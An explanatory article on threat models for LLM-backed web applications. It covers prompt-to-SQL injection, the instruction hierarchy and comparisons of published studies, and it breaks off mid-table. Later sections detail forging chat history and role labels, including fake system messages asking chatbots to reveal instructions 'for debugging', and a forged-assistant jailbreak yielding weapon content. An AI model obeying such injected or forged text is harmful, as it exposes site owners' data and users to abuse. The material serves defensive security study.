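# Attacker Assumptions for LLM-Backed Web Applications: Interface Access Without Server, Database or Weight Access

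## An LLM-backed web application and its trust boundaries

An LLM-backed web application is a website or web service in which a large language model (LLM) processes what users type and may query data or call other software as a result. The model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Examples include customer-service chatbots, translation features and tools that summarise user comments.

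Many security studies of LLM-backed web applications assume an attacker who can submit any text through the public interface but starts with no access to the server, the database or the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves). This person can be called an "interface-only attacker". The assumption is part of a study's threat model, which describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and what the study leaves out of scope. How much the attacker's lack of access protects the application depends on where the attacker's text goes after it leaves the browser, which is easiest to follow on one particular site.

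### One question on a job-posting site

Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2025), in *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, built a small job marketplace to study attacks on chatbots that query databases. An ordinary site of this kind has a browser page, server code and a database. The chatbot adds a model, in their case an early version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and LangChain, a ready-made middleware library that passes text between the server, the model and the database. The database holds one table of users and one of job postings. A user called Alice asks the chatbot for the five best-paid jobs in London.

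Alice's browser sends the question to the server code, which passes it to LangChain. LangChain inserts it at the end of a prompt template. The template instructs the model to act as an expert in PostgreSQL, the database software, and to write a query in SQL, the language used to give such databases commands. It also caps the number of rows, lists the tables and columns, and sets out a format in which the question is followed by three fields for the model to complete: SQL query, SQL result and answer. If left to run, the model would fill in all three fields at once and make up the query results, so LangChain makes it stop at the result field and receives only the query.

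LangChain runs that query on the database, appends the resulting rows to the prompt and calls the model a second time. Now the model has real figures to work from and completes the answer, with a product manager's job at 120,000 at the top. The server code returns the answer to Alice's browser. (LangChain also offers an "SQL agent", which can run several queries for one question.)

| Hop | Who determines the text | Whose privileges apply |
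|---|---|---|
| Browser to server code | Alice | Alice's, as a visitor to the site |
| Server code to LangChain | Alice | The application's |
| LangChain to model | The developer (template) and Alice (last line) | The application's account with the model provider |
| Model to LangChain | The model, working from both texts | None: the query is still only text |
| LangChain to database | The same | The chatbot's database account |
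| Database to model | Whoever wrote the stored records | The application's account with the model provider |
| Model to browser, by way of the server | The model, working from everything above | Those of Alice's browser session |

Alice's wording shapes the query that LangChain sends to the database, but none of the limits on Alice's access apply to that query. In the code that Pedro and colleagues print, the server passes on the question without any information about who asked it. In their test site, the chatbot's database connection is allowed to access every table and run any type of SQL statement. The prompt template contains rules, including one to use only the tables it lists, but the database can't enforce them because it never receives them.

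A trust boundary is a point where data passes from a part the defender does not control to one the defender relies on. Web developers have long drawn one between the browser and the server code. The chatbot adds others that are easier to miss. Model output enters the database engine. Stored records enter the prompt, including job descriptions written by other users. The final answer enters a browser page, which matters if the page renders it as more than plain text.

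A trust boundary on the output side of the model marks the model as untrusted, even though the site's owner chose it and pays for it. In *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models*, written for the security consultancy NCC Group, Brauchler (2024) recommends that architects treat the model as a potential threat actor and deny it any asset they would deny an attacker. This applies even if the model has no bad intentions, because its output depends on its input, the attacker writes part of that input, and nobody can predict what every possible input will produce.

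Security engineers call a component that acts on the text it receives a sink. Examples include database engines, browser pages, and programs that fetch whatever web address they receive. An attacker with only interface access cannot reach the database directly, but can influence model output that does reach it. That is enough for prompt-to-SQL injection, in which a typed question leads the model to write a harmful query that the application then runs.

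The general pattern, called the confused deputy problem, is older than language models. Someone gets a program to use its privileges on their behalf when they lack those privileges themselves. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, classes LLM applications as confused deputies. He argues that engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, but that a language model is "inherently confusable". *Web LLM attacks*, training material from the web-security company PortSwigger, compares the situation to server-side request forgery, where an attacker gets a server to send requests to a machine that the attacker can't contact.

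PortSwigger tells developers to treat every interface the model can call as publicly accessible. David C similarly puts the possible damage at the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to those tools. This is an upper limit, since the model may decline to write the query, and code between the model and the database may reject it. It still seems the right planning assumption, because the alternative is to rely on the model declining every time.

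### Message roles, tool calls and the instruction hierarchy

LangChain's template puts everything into one block of text. Most current interfaces to models instead take a list of messages, each labeled with a role that identifies its source. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, defines five roles. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, user messages from the end user, assistant messages from the model, and tool messages from programs such as a search engine or a code interpreter.

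Other providers classify messages a little differently. *When Context Gets Root* (2026), a study of software built around models, maps the message types of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google onto three levels, with system-level instructions at the top, user messages in the middle and tool results at the bottom. Anthropic places tool results inside user messages, but the study still assigns them to the lowest level. The term "system prompt" usually means the developer's instructions, which the application places in the model's input before the user's messages. In OpenAI's scheme, most of that text would carry the developer label.

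A tool call is the message-based counterpart of the LangChain loop. The developer's message lists the available tools and describes how to address them. The model then writes a message addressed to one of them, such as a database-query tool, with the query as its content. The application runs the tool, appends the result under the tool role and calls the model again. The model only writes the request, and the application's code determines whether to carry it out and with which credentials.

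The application also sets the role labels. According to OpenAI, developers may send any sequence of developer, user and assistant messages, including assistant messages that no model wrote. The labels are therefore only as reliable as the code that assembles the message list, and a server that accepts this list from the browser lets the attacker forge them.

Labels only help if the model takes them into account, and in early 2024 models often gave them little weight. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) compared these models to an operating system that runs every program in kernel mode, with full rights over the machine. They proposed that models rank instructions by source, and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to do so using two kinds of examples.

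When lower-ranking instructions were compatible with higher-ranking ones, the researchers split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and placed them at different levels. They then trained the model to give the answer that the whole request would have received. When instructions conflicted, they trained the model to answer as though it had never seen the lower-ranking text. The second method alone would teach a model to ignore its users, so the balance between the two matters. Robustness rose by up to 63% on their tests, but they wrote that their models were "likely still vulnerable to powerful adversarial attacks".

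*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), also from OpenAI, states the rule formally. The rule starts with $R$, the set of all possible responses, and goes through the roles in the order system, developer, user, tool. For each role, $C$ is the set of responses that satisfy its instructions. If $R$ and $C$ overlap, $R$ shrinks to $R \cap C$. Otherwise, $R$ stays the same and the model ignores the conflicting instructions.

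Each role in turn may narrow the set of acceptable responses but must leave at least one. Suppose the job site's developer message permits only queries that read job postings. If a user asks for the postings sorted by salary, that narrows the set, and the model should comply. No response in the set can satisfy a request to change somebody's phone number, so the model should disregard the request.

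Read literally, the rule would also have the model follow an instruction in a tool result whenever no higher-ranking instruction conflicts with it. For example, the chatbot might well follow an instruction in a job posting to list that posting first. OpenAI's *Model Spec* is stricter and gives tool results and quoted text no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction delegates it to them.

Trained models do not always keep to the rule. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini further, with a second model generating attacks on it during training, and its average robustness over 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against human testers who adapted their attacks, it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, a large gain that still left nearly 12% of cases in which the model followed the lower-ranking text. GPT-5-Mini is a small model from 2025 and newer ones may well do better, but a higher rate would still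 not be a guarantee. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites several recent evaluations of commercial models in which the ranking proved brittle.

One possible reason is how models represent roles internally. In ordinary training data, the label and style of a message always agree, so a model can learn to recognise a speaker by either. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) reports that models go by style when the two conflict, and that injected text written in the style of a more privileged role gains that role's privileges. Database permissions do not depend on the style of a request.

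Even a model that follows the hierarchy perfectly can rank only texts that the application keeps separate, and LangChain's template puts Alice's question in the same string as the developer's rules. Wallace and colleagues warn against this layout and advise developers to put their instructions in the system message and outside text in the user message. The ranks are also coarse. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that training fixes the set of role labels. The job site therefore has no role that marks one employer's postings as more trusted than another's.

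### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

Prompt injection is text that makes a model depart from the application developer's instructions. It helps to identify the attacker and the target. Wallace and colleagues distinguish up to three parties to an LLM product: the application's developer, its user, and third parties whose text the model reads.

In direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker and sends the text to the model himself, against the builder's wishes. On the job site, he types it into the chat box. In indirect prompt injection, the text is in other content that the model reads, and the user may be innocent. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in his own CV telling the model to approve it, without ever accessing the recruiter's system. On the job site, a posting could contain such an instruction, with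 Alice as the victim.

Jailbreaking is an attempt to get past the safety behaviour that a model's maker trained into it, for instance to obtain instructions for a weapon. The attacker breaks the maker's rules, and no application needs to be involved. The programmer Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", objected in a March 2024 post to people confusing it with jailbreaking. By his test, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* quotes, an attack is prompt injection only if somebody has joined untrusted input to a developer's trusted prompt.

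Usage remains divided. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, a vendor's blog post, notes that two widely used catalogues of attacks, OWASP's top ten for LLM applications and MITRE ATLAS, classify jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. The narrower usage is more helpful for the job site. A query that lists every user's phone number breaks the site's rules, but the request for it may look ordinary to a model whose safety training concerns weapons and abuse. A model that resists jailbreaks well can therefore still fail to protect a database.

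### The four parts of a threat model, for this site

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes attackers by their goals, capabilities and knowledge. A threat model for an actual system also needs to state what the attacker is assumed not to have.

An attacker on the job site has the two goals that Pedro and colleagues name: to read information in the database that the attacker has no right to see, and to insert, change or delete records without authorisation.

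An attacker's knowledge is usually described on a scale. CADE's *NIST report unveils the tactics behind machine learning exploits* places white-box attackers, who know the system fully, at one end and black-box attackers, who have only limited access, at the other. Black-box access to a model means that the attacker can send inputs and see outputs, but cannot see the weights, the gradients (which measure how a small change to the input or the weights would alter the output) or any other internal state. White-box access includes all of these.

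The job site gives its visitors less than black-box access to the model. Alice controls only the last line of the first prompt, and the server returns only the final answer, so she doesn't ordinarily see the SQL query her question produced. Pedro and colleagues do not specify in their threat model whether the attacker knows the template or the table names.

The attacker can type anything into the chat box. He can also fill in the site's ordinary web forms, which save data to the database. This route is easy to overlook because no model is involved when he submits the form. However, a job posting he submits today can enter the prompt when Alice asks her question next week.

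Under the three exclusions in the opening definition, the attacker starts with no access to the server, no account on the database and no access to the weights. These exclusions don't limit what the attacker's text may cause later, so a study in which the attacker ends up reading the whole table of users is still consistent with them.

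## How published threat models describe this attacker

Few published studies state all three of those exclusions. Pedro and colleagues, who built the job site, state none of them. Their preprint specifies only the attacker's two goals and access to a web browser, the chatbot and the site's ordinary forms. Read literally, it doesn't rule out an attacker who already has a database password, although such an attacker would have little reason to use the chatbot.

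In *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications*, their revision for the 2025 International Conference on Software Engineering, Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues add that the attacker knows neither the source code nor the database schema (the layout of tables and columns). They still don't say what access the attacker lacks. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), summarizing this work in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, describe the attacker as an external web user without direct access to the database.

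Because of the sentence added in the conference version, the attack starts by getting the chatbot to reveal the schema. An attacker who doesn't know the table names has to learn them before steering the model towards a particular query. The preprint's attacker could be someone who already knew the schema, such as a former employee.

### Eight threat models side by side

Seven other studies assume a broadly similar attacker. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian attack their own concert-ticket site, whose chatbot can fetch URLs. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) examines 17 ready-made chatbot plugins, used largely by small businesses and organisations. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) formally defines prompt injection, using the example of a program that screens CVs for a hiring manager. *Evaluating the Efficacy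 of LLM Safety Solutions* (Palit and Woods, 2025) tests security products that filter a model's inputs and outputs.

Two papers concern prompt leaking, in which an attacker gets an application to reveal its system prompt. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this works on 1,200 public applications. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) proposes AdvGuard, a monitor that checks a user's successive queries for signs of this attack. The last of the seven papers, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), was produced on behalf of the industry consortium MLCommons and measures how well eight openly available models resist jailbreaks.

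Few of these authors name a victim outright, so that column is partly inference.

| Study | Input channels | Login | Prior knowledge | Attempts | Victim | Exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedro and colleagues, conference version | Chatbot and web forms, through a browser | Not stated | No source code or schema | No limit; the attacker refines prompts until one works | The site and its other users | None listed |
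| Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian | A chat endpoint and an endpoint that stores text about an event | No credentials | That a URL-fetching tool exists; can guess common paths | Not stated | The site and its other users | All other endpoints; the internal network |
| Kaya and colleagues | Network requests to the plugin; reviews or comments, if the site permits them | No special privileges | Which plugin the site uses | Not stated | The site owner and other visitors | Unrelated plugins; ordinary web flaws |
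| Liu and colleagues | The data that the application processes | Not stated | That the application uses a model | Not stated | Whoever relies on the answer | Changes to the instruction prompt; tampering with the model |
| Palit and Woods | Chat interfaces and LLM-backed applications | Not stated | Little or nothing about the model | Not stated | The owner, users and third parties | Poisoning, backdoors, suffixes found by gradient search |
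| Yang and colleagues | The public interface | Not stated | No system prompt or model internals | Unrestricted | The application's developer | None listed |
| Nayan and colleagues | Text queries | Not stated | No system prompt or model internals | Many, within one session | The application's developer | Cooperating accounts, retrieved documents, tools, side channels, compromised infrastructure, training-time attacks |
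| Maple and colleagues | One text prompt | Not stated | No system prompt or model internals | One | People whom the safety rules protect | Further turns, tools, images, prompt extraction, surrounding infrastructure |

All eight would pass as "interface access only". An attack that works for one of these attackers may still be impossible for another.

### What the attacker can send

A person typing into a chat box controls one message at a time. Kaya and colleagues let their attacker send network requests to the plugin and choose their contents. For eight of the plugins, those contents include the conversation history, which the attacker can rewrite. Pedro and colleagues describe an attacker who opens the web application in a browser and "interacts with it via a chatbot interface". A strict reading of this would exclude forged conversations, even though common browsers include tools for inspecting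 and resending requests.

Most of these studies assume that the attacker's text reaches the model labeled as user input. Kaya and colleagues instead treat this as a property that an application may or may not have, and concentrate on attackers who try to get text into a more privileged role.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian give the attacker of their ticket site two public endpoints (addresses at which the server accepts requests), one for chatting and one that stores arbitrary text about an event. In four of their five attack scenarios, the attacker writes to the chatbot directly. In the other, he leaves a review containing a hidden instruction, and the chatbot reads it when somebody else asks about the concert. Removing the storage endpoint from the threat model would rule out only that scenario.

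Liu and colleagues instead split a prompt into an instruction, which sets the task, and data, which the model works on. Their attacker can write anything in the data but can't change the instruction. The application normally sends the model $s \oplus x$, where $s$ is the instruction, $x$ is the data and $\oplus$ joins two strings. The attacker replaces $x$ with $\tilde{x}$, so the model receives $s \oplus \tilde{x}$ and carries out a task the attacker chose. This fits the CV screener well, because the hiring manager's application supplies the question and the applicant supplies the CV.

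This definition is harder to apply to the job site's chat box. If LangChain's template is the instruction, then Alice's question is data, and the definition covers an attacker who types in her place. But Liu and colleagues also allow the user to supply the instruction, and a question about well-paid jobs in London looks a lot like an instruction. On that reading, their threat model covers only the author of a malicious job posting, not a malicious user of the chatbot. Palit and Woods adopt the definition and apply it to both direct and indirect injection, so they evidently prefer the first, broader reading.

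Maple and colleagues give their attacker the narrowest channel. The attacker sends text to a model and reads its text replies, and tools are out of scope. Prompt-to-SQL injection can't occur here because nothing would run the query. The results measure how well the model keeps to its safety rules, so they give a site owner only indirect evidence of how the same model would behave with a database attached.

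### Who he is and what he already knows

Only Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian state explicitly that their attacker holds no credentials. The conference version of the job-site study does not specify this, but in one of its tests the prompt includes the logged-in user's ID, so an ordinary account seems compatible with the design. If anyone can chat on such a site but only registered employers can post jobs, an anonymous visitor can attack directly through the chat, and a registered employer can also attack indirectly through job posts. Kaya and colleagues allow for both cases by letting their attacker post content "if permitted".

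In several papers, the attacker has useful knowledge as well as access. The attacker on the ticket site knows that the chatbot has a tool for fetching web addresses, and he can guess internal addresses that follow common naming conventions. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian defend this assumption as typical of attacks in which an outsider directs a server's requests, because the outsider never sees the internal network and must rely on standard set-ups. Kaya and colleagues make the modest assumption that the attacker can work out which plugin a site uses, for example from its network traffic, which lets him practise on his own copy of the plugin first.

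In the two prompt-leaking papers, the attacker starts without the system prompt because his goal is to obtain it. The attacker on the job site would use the prompt to reach a different goal. LangChain's template contains the table and column names, so anyone who extracts it also learns what the attacker in the conference version is assumed not to know.

### How often he may try, and at what cost

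Maple and colleagues allow the attacker one prompt and one reply, with no memory of earlier exchanges. He couldn't, for example, ask the job site's chatbot for its table names and then use them in a second prompt. They therefore report results per prompt. Models gave unsafe replies to 11.08% of plain hazardous requests and to 18.65% of the same requests in disguise. An attacker who can try twenty disguises needs only one to work, so his chance of success may be considerably higher than 18.65%.

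Yang and colleagues, by contrast, let the attacker send unrestricted queries and repeat them at will. In their own measurements, they sent each query ten times to account for randomness in the replies. Nayan and colleagues describe repeated querying in more detail. Their attacker chooses when to send queries, mixes them with innocent ones, and learns from every answer, including refusals. However, the attacker must work within a single session and can't use a second account.

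This restriction follows from the design of the defence. AdvGuard records each session's queries separately and checks them for suspicious similarities. An attacker who spread queries over five accounts would leave five short records, each perhaps with too few queries to raise suspicion. Nayan and colleagues also exclude attacks delivered only through retrieved documents or tools, such as an instruction planted in a job posting, which wouldn't appear in the user queries that the defence monitors.

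Palit and Woods assume an attacker with limited skill and resources, so they exclude adversarial suffixes, among other attacks. These suffixes are strings that make a model comply with a request when appended to it. Finding them takes a computer search that uses the model's gradients, and Palit and Woods consider this search too demanding for their attacker. They cite earlier research reporting that most real attacks on machine-learning systems use simple methods.

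An attacker without access to the target model can still search for these strings on his own model and paste the result into someone else's chat box. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian cite earlier work showing that such suffixes transfer from one model to another. Nayan and colleagues exclude white-box attacks but test AdvGuard against PLeak, which prepares its queries on stand-in models. So a string composed with full access to one model can count as a black-box attack on another, and whether a study includes it depends on how much effort its authors think the attacker would make.

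### The same exclusion in an attack paper and a defence paper

Liu and colleagues offer a rule for judging these choices. An attack is more impressive the less knowledge and capability it assumes, while a defence should be credited for allowing the attacker more of both. Kaya and colleagues leave out ordinary web flaws, which strengthens their findings because their attacks succeed without them. Nayan and colleagues leave out cooperating accounts, which narrows the protection they can claim for AdvGuard, and they acknowledge that lower measured leakage does not establish formal confidentiality.

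The benchmark belongs with the defence papers here. A model that does well on it has resisted a single attempt by an attacker who had no tools to target, which isn't enough evidence for a site owner whose visitors can try repeatedly.

Threat models also describe the defender. Yang and colleagues assume the operator of a large platform, who typically has access to the model's weights but prefers not to alter them because other products use the same model. Their proposed defence adds a learned string of numbers, rather than words, to the model's input. The owner of the job site rents the model from OpenAI and has no more access to its weights than Alice does, so he couldn't add such a string. Nayan and colleagues assume a defender who sees only the queries and a session identifier, which is closer to the owner's position.

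### Ordinary web flaws and the AI Village threat model

*Threat Modeling LLM Applications*, by the security consultant GTKlondike, defines its scope in unusual detail. He wrote it for the AI Village, a community concerned with the security of AI systems, in the week that the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) began work on its list of risks for LLM applications. He assumes that the surrounding website follows OWASP's general advice for web applications, so he leaves out traditional application flaws. He also ignores denial of service, in which an attacker makes a service unavailable to others, whereas Palit and Woods count it among their attacker's goals.

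In another respect, his attacker is stronger than a visitor to the job site. He treats unrestricted access to the model's programming interface as a threat scenario because people were already seeing it happen. Someone with this access can change settings that the visitor can't, such as the temperature (how random the output is), the length of the reply and the choice of model.

It can be hard to tell which flaws are ordinary and therefore out of scope. Suppose the job site displays text without neutralising any code in it. If an attacker puts a script in a job description, it runs in the browser of everyone who opens the posting. This is cross-site scripting, a traditional flaw, so GTKlondike would leave it out. If the attacker instead gets the chatbot to write the script into an answer, GTKlondike counts it as a threat because he treats model output as untrusted.

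The page has the same flaw in both cases. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian argue that the model usually opens another route to an existing weakness rather than creating a new one. If they are right, a study that excludes ordinary web flaws has excluded some routes to a weakness, but the weakness itself may still be in scope. A site owner can close both routes by making the page display all text safely, without having to decide which one is in scope.

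GTKlondike's threat model probably covers the job site, though this case is harder because the chatbot's database account can read and change every table. General security advice would forbid that access, so one could say that the site fails his opening assumption. But he also assumes that nothing checks authorisation between the model and the other internal components, and the job site is a good example of this. That assumption is more specific, so it should probably take precedence.

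### NIST, OWASP and MITRE ATLAS

The standard catalogues of attacks divide the subject differently. NIST (2025), in the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, sorts attacks on generative AI by the attacker's objective and then by the capability that each attack requires. There are four of these capabilities:

- Query access, the ability to send the model inputs, is enough for direct prompt injection, jailbreaking and attempts to extract the system prompt.
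- Resource control is power over outside material that the model will read, such as documents or web pages. Indirect prompt injection depends on it.
- Training data control allows an attacker to poison what the model learns from.
- Model control allows him to alter the model itself, for instance by retraining it to drop its safety behaviour.

In a presentation on the taxonomy, Vassilev also lists control over source code, which none of the eight studies grants.

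The attacker on the job site has two of the four powers in NIST's scheme. The chat box gives him query access, and the form for new postings gives him resource control. The scheme is helpful here because the term "public interface" doesn't distinguish between these two powers. Yang and colleagues use that term but describe only queries, so their attacker apparently has only query access.

Model control depends partly on how the maker released the model. If the weights are public, anyone can alter a copy, but not the copy that someone else's website uses. Training data control is less clear-cut. GTKlondike sees two likely ways to get it. The attacker could have access like an engineer's, or the developer could accept training data straight from untrusted sources, as Microsoft did with its chatbot Tay. If the job site's owner trained a model on stored conversations, every visitor would have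 a little control over the training data.

OWASP organizes its Top 10 for LLM Applications by risk, and the current edition is dated August 2026 (OWASP, 2026). According to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, prompt injection is still first, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency. The remaining risks are supply chain risks, poisoned data or models, runaway resource use, misinformation, exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in embeddings (the numerical form in which many applications store text for searching) and, in last place, improper handling of the model's output.

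Someone typing into the job site's chat box can exploit most of these. He can inject a prompt and try to read private records or hidden instructions. He can exploit a model that has more power than it needs (excessive agency) and an application that passes on the model's output unchecked (improper output handling). He can also run up the owner's bill, since each question triggers at least two calls to the model. Supply chain attacks, by contrast, need access to software or models before the site installs them. Misinformation can occur without an attacker.

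Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* explains that the new edition renamed "system prompt leakage" to "hidden context exposure", a broader category that covers any text users aren't meant to see but an attacker can read back. On the job site, this would include database rows that a query returned but the final answer left out. Under Yang and colleagues' threat model, an attacker who obtained those rows but not the system prompt would have failed, because the attacker wants only the prompt.

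Improper output handling, the category closest to prompt-to-SQL injection, has dropped to tenth place. That ranking covers LLM applications in general, so the drop does not mean the risk is low for a site that runs any query the model writes.

MITRE ATLAS, the other widely used catalogue, lists techniques that attackers use against AI systems. OWASP links its ten risks to ATLAS, to NIST's work and to CWE, a general list of software weaknesses, so readers can trace an attack across them. Citing one of these categories identifies the attack, but a study must still specify whether the attacker can log in, how often they can try and what they know beforehand.

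### Reports that contain only a prompt

Companies with bug bounty programs, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws, have to decide whether a report that contains only a prompt counts. Responses differed when Yang and colleagues reported leaked system prompts to the operators of six platforms. Alibaba and Baidu classed the leaks as medium-severity vulnerabilities and gave some acknowledgement under their bounty programs. OpenAI, Quora, ByteDance and Tencent acknowledged the reports but assigned no formal severity.

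Yang and colleagues quote OpenAI's public policy that model safety issues fit poorly into a bounty programme because they are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". It is debatable whether a leaked system prompt is a model safety issue in this sense. A few of the leaked prompts contained credentials, including a travel-planning application's key to a mapping service. The developer could have fixed that directly by keeping the key out of the prompt.

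Kaya and colleagues had more success with a flaw that resembles a conventional bug, which let visitors forge the conversation history. The makers of the most widely used plugin in their study, which has a bug bounty programme, fixed it. Another popular plugin remained vulnerable, but its makers added a log warning for when it detects a forgery. A server can keep its own copy of a conversation and ignore the browser's version, but nobody has a comparably reliable test for messages that try to persuade the model. This evidence is thin, but it suggests that flaws exploited by tampering with network requests are more likely to be fixed than those exploited only by typing.

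## The chat box and the network request behind it

When Alice submits a question, a script in the page packs it into a network request and sends it to the job site's server. Nothing in the request proves that the script wrote it. An attacker can use the browser's developer tools to rewrite the request and send the server any request he likes.

The attacker can bypass controls that run in the browser. If the text field stops at 500 characters, he can send 50,000. If the page hides a field, he can fill it in anyway, and if a script removes suspicious words before sending, he can skip the script. These controls still help honest users, who find out early that a question is too long, but only the server can enforce a limit.

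The same is true of any web form. A chatbot's request, however, may carry a good deal more than what the visitor typed.

| Part of the request | Its ordinary purpose | What an attacker may gain by changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Typed message | The visitor's question | Text longer than the page allows, or text its filter would have removed |
| Conversation history | Gives the model the earlier questions and answers | A past that never happened |
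| Role labels | Tell the model who wrote each message | The developer's or the model's label on his own text |
| Conversation and message identifiers | Let the server find the right conversation | Someone else's conversation, if the server doesn't check whose it is |
| Model settings | Set the choice of model, the randomness and the length of replies | Longer or more expensive replies |
| Key for the model provider | Authorises and bills the call | Use of the model without the website |

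No application needs to accept all of these from the browser, but one of the 17 chatbot plugins that Kaya and colleagues examined came close. It ran on more than 130 sites and contacted OpenAI directly from the visitor's browser, which exposed the site owner's key. Anyone who copied the key could write whole requests, and the owner would pay for them. An attacker who starts with the chat box on one of those sites can therefore get roughly the unrestricted model access that GTKlondike assumed.

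### Who keeps the conversation

A language model retains nothing from earlier calls, so the application has to store the conversation somewhere and send it to the model with each new question.

Kaya and colleagues set up each plugin on a test site of their own and read its network traffic. Three plugins kept a connection open for the whole chat and tied the conversation's state to it. The other 14 used ordinary web requests, which are independent of one another. Some of these stored the chat history on the website's or plugin maker's server, or used a storage feature of the model provider. Eight left it in the visitor's browser, which sent some or all of it back with every question. None of the eight checked whether the returned history matched the actual conversation.

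Suppose the job site works this way, and an attacker asks for the phone numbers of everyone who has posted a job. The chatbot refuses, and the attacker's browser stores the refusal as an assistant message to send back to the server with his next question. He replaces it with a message in which the assistant agrees and offers to list the numbers, and then he accepts the offer. The server adds the developer's instructions and passes everything to the model, which continues a conversation in which it appears to have already agreed. He could also have invented the entire exchange before asking anything.

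A forged system message is more direct. The attacker adds an item labeled "system" to the history and writes new instructions in it, for instance telling the chatbot that it is undergoing maintenance and should show developers its settings. The model then receives both the real system prompt and the forged one under the same label. Seven of the eight plugins accepted forged system and assistant messages, and the eighth accepted only forged assistant messages.

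Training a model to rank instructions by source doesn't help much against an attacker who can change a message's label. Kaya and colleagues describe changing a single label as a shift away from the conditions that the training covered. When the attacker forges a system message, the model ranks it exactly as its label requires, but the label is false. Better training in the hierarchy might even make such a forgery more effective.

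Forged assistant messages must work differently, since the model's own earlier replies carry no special authority in the hierarchy. Microsoft's *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think* (2025) attributes their success to the model treating the invented exchange as real and responding with what looks like a fitting next step. In Microsoft's version, the forged message briefly discusses a forbidden topic and ends by offering the forbidden content, and the attacker accepts the offer in the next message.

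Microsoft tried this attack, which is a jailbreak rather than a prompt injection, on 20 models from 2025 and earlier. It made up to five attempts per task and counted a task as completed if any attempt worked. Two older Llama 2 models refused everything. Each of the other 18 completed at least six of the ten tasks with published results, which included writing recipes for ricin and manuals for pipe bombs.

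The post gives no success rate for the same requests without the forged message, so it is hard to tell how much the forgery adds. One task was to write a profanity-filled rant about inflation, which some models might have done without the forged message.

### How common the flaw was

Kaya and colleagues looked for traces of the 17 plugins in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They found 10,417 sites in the August 2024 edition. About 8,000 of these used one of the eight plugins that accept a history from the browser, and two plugins accounted for around four-fifths of those 8,000.

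Some sites have a trace of a chatbot in their page code but no working chatbot. When the researchers visited 200 randomly chosen sites, only 125 had a chatbot that answered. Many of the others had run out of OpenAI credit or had never finished the set-up. If the same share holds for sites using the eight plugins, an attacker could have forged chat histories on about 5,000 sites.

The sample also leaves out the more expensive products that large companies buy, such as Zendesk and Intercom, which the researchers expected to be less prone to these problems. So the figure of eight in 17 applies to cheap, ready-made plugins. Even so, the users of these plugins included local governments, universities and international airports.

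Site owners had little chance of noticing an attack because the plugins' dashboards showed no sign of forged messages. The dashboards displayed the chatbot's original greeting even if the attacker had overwritten it, and they left out all system messages, real or forged.

### Asking 300 live chatbots for their instructions

Kaya and colleagues tested forgery outside the laboratory by trying to obtain the chatbot's system prompt on 300 randomly selected sites that used the most popular plugin. Asking for the prompt directly worked in 1% of cases. When they first inserted a forged message telling the chatbot to reveal its instructions for debugging purposes, they succeeded in 56% of cases using the system label and 55% using the assistant label. Some chatbots revealed their prompts under only one of the two labels, so the researchers obtained prompts from 219 sites, or 73%, in total.

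The researchers couldn't compare these prompts with the originals, so they counted a reply as a leak if at least three of its sentences read like system instructions. A model could in principle have made up those sentences, but that probably didn't happen often, because 76% of the extracted prompts contained more than 80% of a known template, and 31% were exact copies of one.

The similarity to public templates also means that most of these leaks did little harm. Owners had typically added the chatbot's name, the company's address or a preferred tone. Extracting such a prompt revealed which template the site used, but little else that wasn't in the plugin's documentation.

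The gap between 1% and 56% also overstates the label's effect, because the wording differed too. One condition used a plain request, while the other added a story about maintenance and debugging. A fair test would use the same story with different labels.

### The same instructions under three labels

Kaya and colleagues ran that test on their own chatbot, a sales agent for a water bottle brand. They inserted hostile instructions as a system message, an assistant message or part of the user's message. The user-message version represents a plugin that prevents tampering, where the attacker can only type.

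They used 11 models from 2024 and 2025: five from OpenAI (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, a "mini" version of each, and o4-mini), three from Anthropic (Claude Haiku 3.5, Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 4) and three from Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro). Each model ran under three system prompts based on the live sites' own. A lax prompt told the model to act as a sales agent, a hardened one also forbade tasks unrelated to its role, and a stricter version of the hardened prompt banned programming by name.

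The attacker had three goals. In prompt extraction, he wanted the system prompt. In task hijacking, he wanted the sales agent to write a short computer program, which stands for anyone using a model at the owner's expense. In tool hijacking, he wanted to misuse a tool that posts notices to the company's internal Slack chat. The researchers ran each combination ten times per model, with these average numbers of successes:

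| Goal | Label on the attacker's text | Lax prompt | Hardened prompt | Hardened, programming banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
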